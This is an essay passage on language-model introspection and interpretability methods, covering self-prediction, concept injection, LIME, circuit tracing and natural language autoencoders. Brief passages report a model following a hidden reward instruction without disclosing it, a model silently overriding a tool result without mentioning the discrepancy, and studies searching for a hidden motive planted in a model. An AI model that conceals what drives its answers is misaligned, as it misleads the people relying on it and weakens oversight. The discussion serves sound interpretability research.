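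A model can also infer things about itself from its own text. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, described a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. But Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, cite later work showing that such reports depend on the style of the sentence. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Another model could infer the temperature just as well from the same text.

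Researchers have tried several ways of applying Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers to language models.

### Predicting its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. For example, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it what the second character of its response to that prompt would be (here, "u"), and it had to answer without writing any reasoning.

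Language models were bad at predicting their own behaviour until researchers trained them on 30,000 examples of it. GPT-4o's accuracy on new tasks then rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained other models on the same kind of examples so they could try to predict GPT-4o's answers.

| Model whose answers are the target | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
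| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model was better at predicting its own answers than other models were, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's answers levelled off at 35.2%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its answers had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. So its predictions partly followed the change in its behaviour.

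Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model would internally work out "Fuji" and then pick out the second letter. A person can do something similar if you ask her which mountain she would name, because she can simply think of one. This gives her an advantage over an onlooker, but she hasn't observed how the name came to her. Self-simulation would also explain why the models couldn't predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

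Another possible explanation is that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do because they are less similar to it. An officer's identical twin might predict her decisions well without access to her mind. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, accounted for similarity between models and found that it largely explained the advantage models had in reporting their own judgements about language.

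Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Me, Myself, and π* that newer models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, even without special training. They also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the choices it made without reasoning were. This is some evidence that the model has access to its own later behaviour, though asking for a prediction may simply have made its answer less hasty.

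However, the models had no such advantage in predicting whether pressure from a user, such as "Are you sure?", would change their answers. After Binder and colleagues trained them on this task, Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. This question matters more for explanation because chains of thought often leave out influences of this kind.

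### Reporting what it weighs

A model can predict its own answer without reporting what led to it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models how much weight they gave to different attributes, much as Morris and colleagues had asked people choosing homes.

Researchers invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. Each character's preferences consisted of random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were trained on 50 of each character's choices but were not given the weights.

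The researchers worked out from new choices which weights the models were using. They asked the models to report their weights in separate conversations, so that the models couldn't infer the weights from choices they had just made. The table shows how strongly the reports correlated with the weights in use.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original model, which never saw the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
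| Reports after learning from the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The last row comes from characters that the researchers left out of the training on reports. This training also helped with entirely new characters, for whom the models had to rely on their own ideas of what someone would prefer. With these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

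The trained models came close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one experiment with homes, and did better than people choosing films. The comparison is rough, since nobody had trained those people to report their weights. The outsiders in the two studies also had different information, since Morris and colleagues' observers saw all of a person's choices and the original GPT models saw none. Plunkett and colleagues' results therefore rule out common sense as the source of the reports, but they don't show that a model's reports are more accurate than the guesses of someone who has watched it choose.

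Plunkett and colleagues also say that their models may not have been introspecting. Training a model to choose flats with low ceilings for Macbeth might have taught it to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings. It could then report the preference as a stored fact, without observing how it chooses. People do this too. Someone can say she is an impatient person without feeling impatient at the time, because she has already learned this about herself.

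In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for evidence of where a model's reports about itself come from. They distinguish accurate reports, which match the model's behaviour, from *grounded* ones, which arise from the process they describe. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on characters like Macbeth and tested it during training. At an early stage, its choices already fitted the characters' preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although they had never trained the model to report anything. Evidently a model can act on a preference long before it can report it. Two smaller Qwen models ended up with reports that were negatively correlated with their choices.

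Between the two stages, the information about preferences shifted five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues think this may have put it where existing mechanisms could turn it into words. When they trained only the earlier layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, so that it had to store preferences there, its reports became markedly more accurate.

They then compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that did not, and estimated which components each model used to choose and which it used to report. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the similarity between the components used for choosing and those used for reporting averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. This suggests that accurate reports often share a cause with the choices they describe.

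But the two groups overlapped, so the measure can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process. Even a high score doesn't show that a model observes itself choosing, because the choice and the report might both draw on the same stored preference.

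In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe their own internal features and the causal structure of their computations. According to Atkinson and colleagues, the models needed much less training data to explain themselves than to explain other models.

Li's team took their results as evidence of privileged access. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reply in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such an advantage follows from how the models are built, because a model already computes with its own activations, while another model first has to learn to translate them. Similarly, the engineer can read her notebook more easily than a colleague can, but reading it isn't introspection. This is a fair objection to calling the ability introspection, but the descriptions could still be useful if they are accurate.

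### Planting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a model's internal state directly and asked whether it noticed. To find a pattern that stands for text in capital letters, for example, he recorded a model's activations as it processed such text and subtracted its activations on ordinary text. He then added the pattern to the activations while the model was doing something else:

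new activations = old activations + *α* × pattern

In this technique, called *concept injection*, *α* sets the strength. The experimenters told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

When Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two of Anthropic's 2025 models, detected and named it about 20% of the time. They reported the injection at the start of their answers, before they had written anything that they could have inferred it from. With the capitals pattern, for example, Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

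Lindsey sets four requirements for what he calls introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and this dependence must not run through the model's own earlier words. The model must also register the state internally before putting it into words. Suppose we stimulate neurons that make a model more likely to write "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. It may write "I am thinking about love" only because "love" is now the likeliest word to end the sentence. Lindsey asks the model whether a pattern has been injected into its activations, which is harder to answer correctly in this way because a pattern for "love" has no obvious tendency to produce a "yes". He therefore regards a correct "yes" as indirect evidence that the model registered the state before reporting it.

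Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He put the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. When he asked about it, Claude said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its answer depended on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. Yet Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention, so a model can have access to its earlier states and still be wrong about why it said something.

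Lindsey stresses that the models failed much more often than they succeeded, and that they often added details nobody could verify, such as a thought feeling "overly intense".

### Something is wrong, and it must be apples

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one. At the layer where detection worked best, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

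When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8% of cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words with no apparent connection to the injected concept. They came about 12 words into the answer, while correct guesses could take around 40. When the injection stopped before the model began its answer, the model still detected injections about as often. However, it mentioned the right concept less often when the injection was at the middle and later layers.

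Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. If the injection continues, it gradually pushes the model's words towards the right concept. Otherwise, the model names a default concept such as "apple". They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has affected them and then confabulate about what it was.

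Even the evidence that Qwen detects injected thoughts is not entirely convincing. Under strong injection at one layer, it also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to answer yes to strange questions doesn't explain the whole effect at that layer. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

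### What would count as introspection?

Singh and colleagues argue that a test must meet two conditions to establish introspection in a strong sense:

1. *Privileged access*: the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone.
2. *Second-order computation*: the report must come from a state that represents something about another of the model's states, such as "my answer was a guess".

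The second condition is needed because everything a model does depends on its activations. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The program might be very reliable, but like a smoke alarm, it would respond to a trigger without representing anything about itself.

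Singh and colleagues found that some published evidence fails even the first condition. In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, apparently by observing its activations. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the words' initial representations, before the network had processed them in context, and these did at least as well as the model. When they based the labels on an arbitrary pattern of activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

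Another team had asked models to predict how strongly they would hold to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt falsely claimed that the capital was Rome. Classifiers given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models' accuracy.

Concept injection meets the first condition, because nothing in the prompt reveals the injection. But it puts the model in an unusual state, and the model might be responding only to how unusual that state is. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a subject and had to mention it constantly.

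Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, never reported an injection on ordinary trials, but it reported one on 10.9% of the trials with a real injection and 48.5% of the trials with only the obsessive prompt. The false reports are partly understandable, because the only other option was to say that nobody had injected a thought, and the prompt had put one there. But models still failed when they could choose "prompt manipulation" as an answer. In one version of the task, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified 40.2% of real injections and wrongly attributed another 37.6% to the prompt.

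Singh and colleagues' results count against the claim that the models they tested recognise tampering as such, but they don't conclude that models lack introspection. They accept that a system might monitor its own states without knowing where those states came from, just as a person can notice that she is on edge without knowing whether to blame the coffee or her job interview. Their results therefore leave open whether the models monitor themselves in some less specific way. They also couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter those models' activations.

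To find out, Singh and colleagues want evidence from inside the network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some for Gemma 3 27B. Certain features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance. These features suppress later "gate" features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the injected concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's findings.

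The mechanism comes from the later stages of training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Before those stages, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Afterwards it made no false reports but missed most injections. When the researchers removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. So a model may deny noticing anything partly because training gave it a habit of denial.

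This mechanism is more elaborate than a single threshold, but it still works like an alarm. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the rest of the model uses such a signal as information about its own processing, for example to express less confidence in an answer. If Gemma became more cautious whenever these features were active, that would be better evidence of self-monitoring than another correct "yes".

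### Changing its own activations

Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their internal states, using a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback. In the human version, a person in a brain scanner tries to make a circle on a screen grow. The circle's size depends on their brain activity, but nobody tells them how. People can learn to do this by trial and error.

In the version for language models, the model repeats one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it receives a score from 0 to 100, based on whether its activations look more like those for, say, positive or negative text. It has to raise the score. Since the sentence stays the same, it can't succeed just by writing something more cheerful, as models could in an earlier experiment.

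Aoki and colleagues tested four open models at five depths, with sentences about feelings, ethics and facts. They measured the activations and the models' judgements of the sentences, for a total of 120 comparisons. Rewarding one direction rather than the other made a statistically significant difference in 45 of these, but every effect was small. In the sentiment tests they illustrate, activations drifted in the positive direction even when the scores were random.

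A model could fail this task and still be able to observe its states, just as people can feel their hearts racing without being able to slow them. The result does show how much an apparent ability can shrink when the model can no longer use the text as an easier way to succeed.

### Is self-knowledge enough without introspection?

An applicant who wants to know why a model refused him needs an explanation that is accurate and would have been different if the model had decided for another reason. He may not care whether the model introspects in Singh and colleagues' strong sense. A model that reports its weights correctly may give a good explanation without second-order computation.

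Some theories of human self-knowledge require no more than this. Singh and colleagues divide the theories into two families and criticise only the claim that models meet the stricter family's requirements.

| How people know their own states | Philosophers | Could a model's reports qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| An inner sense scans them | David Armstrong, William Lycan | Only with evidence of such a mechanism |
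| They have higher-order thoughts about them | David Rosenthal | Only with evidence of such thoughts |
| They interpret themselves much as they interpret others | Peter Carruthers | Yes, if the model infers its states reliably |
| They consider the world, not their minds | Alex Byrne | Yes, at least for reports of belief |

On Byrne's view, a loan officer finds out whether she believes an applicant is a bad risk by considering the applicant, not her own mind. A model could similarly report what it believes about a question by working out its answer. But this method is less useful for explaining a decision, because the officer can't tell by rereading the file whether the applicant's accent or missed payments influenced her.

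Carruthers's view also allows for explanations, and Ryle would probably have agreed that self-knowledge can come from ordinary observation. Comsa and Shanahan adopt a similarly undemanding definition of introspection for language models, without taking a position on how introspection works in people. On such views, a model that inferred its reasons from its own past decisions could have real self-knowledge. But an outsider with a record of those decisions could know just as much, so the model's explanations would deserve no special trust.

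This matters most when nobody can check the explanation. Plunkett and colleagues could verify their models' reports because they could also work out from thousands of choices how much weight the models gave each factor. A bank could do the same, and would then have little need to ask its model how much missed payments count. It would gain more from self-reports about influences too rare or too well hidden to show up in the decisions it has tested. For those influences, the model's explanation would have to be grounded in what produced the decision. A report that something unusual had happened would not be enough, because the applicant would still need to know whether the cause was his religion, his postcode or an error in his file.

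## Can outsiders explain a network by imitating it or by tracing its mechanism?

A bank that can't rely on its model's own explanations can ask engineers to study the model. They might fit a surrogate that imitates it, or trace the steps inside the network that lead from an application to a refusal. Imitation is easier because the engineers only need to run the model.

### A simple model of one neighbourhood

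A well-known method of imitation is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain one prediction at a time, whatever kind of model made it. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the complex model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and counts copies more if they are closer to the original. If *f* is the complex model, *g* is the simple one and *x* is the original input, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

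the sum over all copies *z* of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*² ÷ σ²). *D* is the distance between *z* and *x*, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as that distance grows. A limit on the number of features keeps *g* short enough to read.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The program was 94% accurate on posts it hadn't been trained on. But for one post, the words LIME weighted most heavily included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone can see from that list of words that the program will probably fail on other texts, which isn't apparent from the accuracy figure.

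Suppose a bank has a network that checks applications for joint loans. Flag A is present if the applicant ticked the box for a joint loan, and flag B is present if the file names a second borrower. The network refuses an application when exactly one flag is present, because the file is then inconsistent.

| Box ticked (A) | Second borrower named (B) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (approval) |
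| 1 | 0 | 1 (refusal) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (refusal) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (approval) |

One applicant ticked the box but named nobody, so her file is (1, 0). With two flags we can try every combination instead of sampling. If we count her own case and the two that differ from it by one flag, and ignore the case that differs by both, the best simple formula is

refusal score = A − B

This gives the right output in all three cases. It implies that ticking the box raised her chance of refusal and that naming a second borrower would have lowered it. Another applicant named a second borrower but forgot to tick the box, so his file is (0, 1). The same procedure now gives B − A, which implies that naming a second borrower raised his chance of refusal and that ticking the box would have lowered it.

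Each formula correctly predicts what would happen if its applicant changed one answer. But suppose the first applicant makes both changes her explanation suggests, unticking the box and naming a second borrower. Her formula gives a score of −1, which looks even safer than an approval, but the network refuses her again. The network refuses applicants whose two answers contradict each other, and no weighted sum of the two flags can express that rule.

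The weights on A and B also depend on σ. If a case one flag away counts *p* times as much as the applicant's own case, a case two flags away counts *p*² times as much. For the first applicant, the weight on A is then (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + *p*), and the weight on B is the negative of that. The weight on A is 0.82 if *p* is 0.1 and 0.33 if *p* is 0.5. If *p* is 1, so that all four cases count equally, both weights are zero and the formula implies that neither flag matters.

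Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the result to the user. They also point out that an explanation can use the wrong kind of features. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", for example, a list of important patches can't explain the label.

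LIME can't try every altered copy of a realistic input, so it has to sample them. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made their method fairly robust to sampling noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, treats sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that LIME users shouldn't overlook.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogate models are the wrong tool when a lot is at stake. If a surrogate agreed with the original model in every case, the bank could use it in place of the original. A surrogate that agrees in only 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether her case is one of them.

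Matching a model's outputs isn't enough to explain it either. Rudin imagines a program that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the available data, a surrogate model could predict the program's outputs fairly well from race. An explanation based on the surrogate would then be that the person is black, although the program never used race.

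Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. In Rudin's view, COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Such a summary can still help people worried about unequal treatment see how a program's predictions differ between groups.

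Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish *behavioural* from *explanatory* faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the steps inside the model. A surrogate that used race could be only behaviourally faithful.

One reply to Rudin is that scientists often explain things with inaccurate models. A physicist can explain a pendulum by treating it as a point on a weightless string, with no air around it. No such pendulum exists, but the model explains why longer pendulums swing more slowly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that people only ever interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision". If so, an error somewhere in a surrogate doesn't disqualify it as an explanation.

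This seems right, but it doesn't justify every surrogate. The physicist's model keeps the two things that determine the swing, length and gravity, and leaves out things that make little difference. The surrogate that used race leaves out the real causes and uses a correlate instead. The formula A − B is a better idealisation, since it includes the right causes and is exact for any single change, but the applicant can't tell from the formula where it stops working. Physicists know roughly when to stop trusting the simple pendulum because they have a better theory of pendulums. To know when to stop trusting a surrogate, the engineers need knowledge of the network that they had hoped to do without.

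Rudin would rather use models that people can read in the first place, like the lending rule. For predicting arrests, she cites a model with three rules about age and past crimes that is as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. Her argument is strong when the data come as a table of meaningful features. But no one has a similarly simple set of rules that can do what a large language model does, so we may have to look inside the model to explain it.

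### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They described these workings in terms of *features*, patterns of internal activity that often stand for something recognisable, such as "Texas" or "a number that ends in 9". They used features rather than individual neurons because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things.

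When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses several paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, with the equivalent of a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together the two paths produce 95.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had used the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced the calculation in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before, so Haiku's explanation was plausible but unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a different process.

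The researchers drew the steps as an *attribution graph*. Each point is a feature that is active on a particular prompt, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the answer. Such a graph is only a hypothesis, so they tested it by changing features in the original network and observing what happened. This applies Woodward's test to the inside of a model.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on addition. When they reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, the path for the last digit collapsed, but the path for the size stayed mostly intact. Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit we would get from adding 9 to itself. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted the size path but not the last-digit path. However, when they reversed the features for a number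 ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although 6 plus 6 ends in 2. They therefore warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

A traced mechanism is more convincing when researchers can swap one step for another and predict the new answer. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows a step in between, where features for Texas become active, and a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a similar sentence about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

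The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, and the feature helped Haiku predict it. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. It would be a strange coincidence for their account of one sum to work so well on a bibliography if they had misunderstood the feature.

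### What the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from those successes. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Tracing also relies on imitation. To find the features, Ameisen and colleagues trained a *replacement model*, which substitutes more readable components for part of the original network. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features. The best replacement for a smaller test network chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts, after the researchers had removed the easiest ones.

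When researchers study a particular prompt, they add corrections for everything the replacement model gets wrong, so that its output matches the original model's exactly. The corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. In one case, someone disguised a request for malicious software with jumbled capitals, and almost everything in the relevant part of the graph was an error node.

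Ameisen and colleagues accept that a replacement model with the same output as the original might use different mechanisms. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, a formula that matches a curve near one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. The comparison also fits LIME's surrogates. But the replacement model has to imitate each layer of the network, not just the final answer, and the researchers then test its steps on the original. In one such test, the influence that the graphs predicted between pairs of features had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and got much worse over many layers.

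The method leaves some of the most interesting steps unexplained. Language models use a mechanism called attention to move information between parts of a text, and the graphs don't explain why attention goes where it does. For example, the researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, Haiku answered B because a feature marked B as the correct answer, but the graph doesn't show how Haiku recognised that 1945 was correct. A loan applicant would likewise learn little from being told that the network refused her because its "refuse" feature was active.

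People also have to decide what each feature means, usually by reading examples of text that activate it. Even with addition, Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes relying on such examples. They thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was a feature for sums that end in 5. They could correct this by testing every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. An engineer at the bank who labels a feature "unreliable borrower" has no complete set of cases to check the label against.

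### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which presents a method that produces ordinary sentences instead of graphs. The method uses two models, both of which start as copies of the model being studied. The *verbalizer* receives the activations that the studied model computed at one layer for one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The *reconstructor* predicts the original activations from those paragraphs alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this a round trip from activation to text and back.

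Let *h* be the original list of activations and *ĥ* the rebuilt one. Training aims to minimise

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

which adds up the squared differences between the two lists. The researchers report their results as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − loss ÷ (average squared distance between *h* and the mean activation)

Suppose always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50, and the reconstructor's error is 0.15. Then the fraction is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and guessing the mean would score 0. The researchers first trained the two models on summaries of text that another Claude model had written, which typically gave a score between 0.3 and 0.4. After the full training, the scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

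In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before it started the second line.

To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Opus's activations at that point. When the added difference was large enough, Opus stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

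An edit that contains the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned anything. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. A user asked Opus for an odd number, but a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activations to match, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. Because the edit concerned the reward rather than which number to write, this is better evidence that the description had captured something that influenced the choice. But Opus's behaviour in this test was fragile, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

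The descriptions also contain false details. One description of the couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which the couplet doesn't contain. Another, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these confabulations, although the verbalizer is describing another model's activations and not its own behaviour. They found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

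### Does a good reconstruction make the text an explanation?

A good reconstruction shows that the text contains a lot of information about the activations, but not that people can find it by reading. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up, which is why the researchers began training with readable summaries. They later paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French, and the scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a private code in the finished versions.

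The verbalizer might also score well by repeating the model's input, because the activations depend on it. A reader would then learn what the input was but not how the model processed it. Some descriptions do quote the input, but they can't repeat all of it, because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the researchers trained on activations from longer texts.

A more serious problem is that a model can represent something without using it. Suppose the bank's language model reads an application and its activations contain information about both the applicant's religion and his missed payments. A description that mentions both should help reconstruct the activations, whichever one led to the refusal. The score also measures how large the error is, not how much it matters. At a score of 0.7, the missing 30% of the variance could include whatever led to the refusal. To find out what did, we would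 have to change the activations and see whether the decision changed, as the researchers did with the mouse and the reward.

The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so its descriptions may include inferences that the activations don't contain. If it detects missed payments and a refusal, it can add that one led to the other, just as Nisbett and Wilson's observers guessed why people made their choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as the most worrying objection to their method. They add that the descriptions cover what the activations contain at one point, not the algorithm the model is running.

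They therefore use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they check in other ways. In one case, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus used the tool but reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer, and an attribution graph supported this.

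Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. Descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language. The descriptions helped them find the explanation, which was a fact about the training data that no single activation contains.

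The method also often fails. Anthropic reports a test in which automated investigators tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had given a model. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when they could use these descriptions but not the training data. Without the descriptions, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model.

### Choosing between explanations

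In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the philosophy of science to work out what researchers should look for in a mechanistic explanation. It must be causal, which for them means it goes step by step from input to output without gaps. It must also be falsifiable, meaning it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Among explanations that qualify, they favour those that are simple and hard to vary.

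They take the last idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is easy to vary if we can keep adjusting it to fit awkward results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by

log(accuracy) − complexity

and call it hard to vary if no small change would improve the score. For example, we could patch the account of 36 + 59 by adding that Haiku answers 91 when someone reverses the features for a number ending in 9. The patched account fits one more result, but it is longer, and it gives us no reason to have expected 91 instead of 93. If the extra length costs more than the extra accuracy gains, the patch makes the explanation worse.

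The three methods do well on different criteria.

| | LIME's formula | Traced path for 36 + 59 | Text from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Only about inputs, with no steps in between | Yes, where interventions support it | Only where someone has tested an edit |
| Falsifiable | Yes, by running the model on a nearby case | Yes, by suppressing a feature | Easily for claims about the input, less so for claims about the model's plans |
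| Simple | Yes | Only after a lot of pruning | Easy to read, but long and repetitive |
| Hard to vary | No, since changing σ can change the weights | Fairly, since the same feature works in other contexts | No, since many details could be different |

The criteria can conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that researchers don't yet have a good definition of simplicity. Explanations can rank differently depending on whether we count their parts, measure the length of their descriptions or find the shortest program that would generate each one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also criticise research on circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task, for mostly studying each circuit separately. The work on the feature that helps Haiku with both sums and journal references is an encouraging exception.

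### One network, two algorithms

These criteria matter more because careful tests don't always rule out all but one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and produced what looked like valid explanations of the same model, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other.

We can see how tests might fail to decide between explanations by looking inside the network that checks joint loans. Suppose it computes two numbers and combines them:

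*p* = A + B

*q* = 1 if both flags are present, and 0 otherwise

output = *p* − 2*q*

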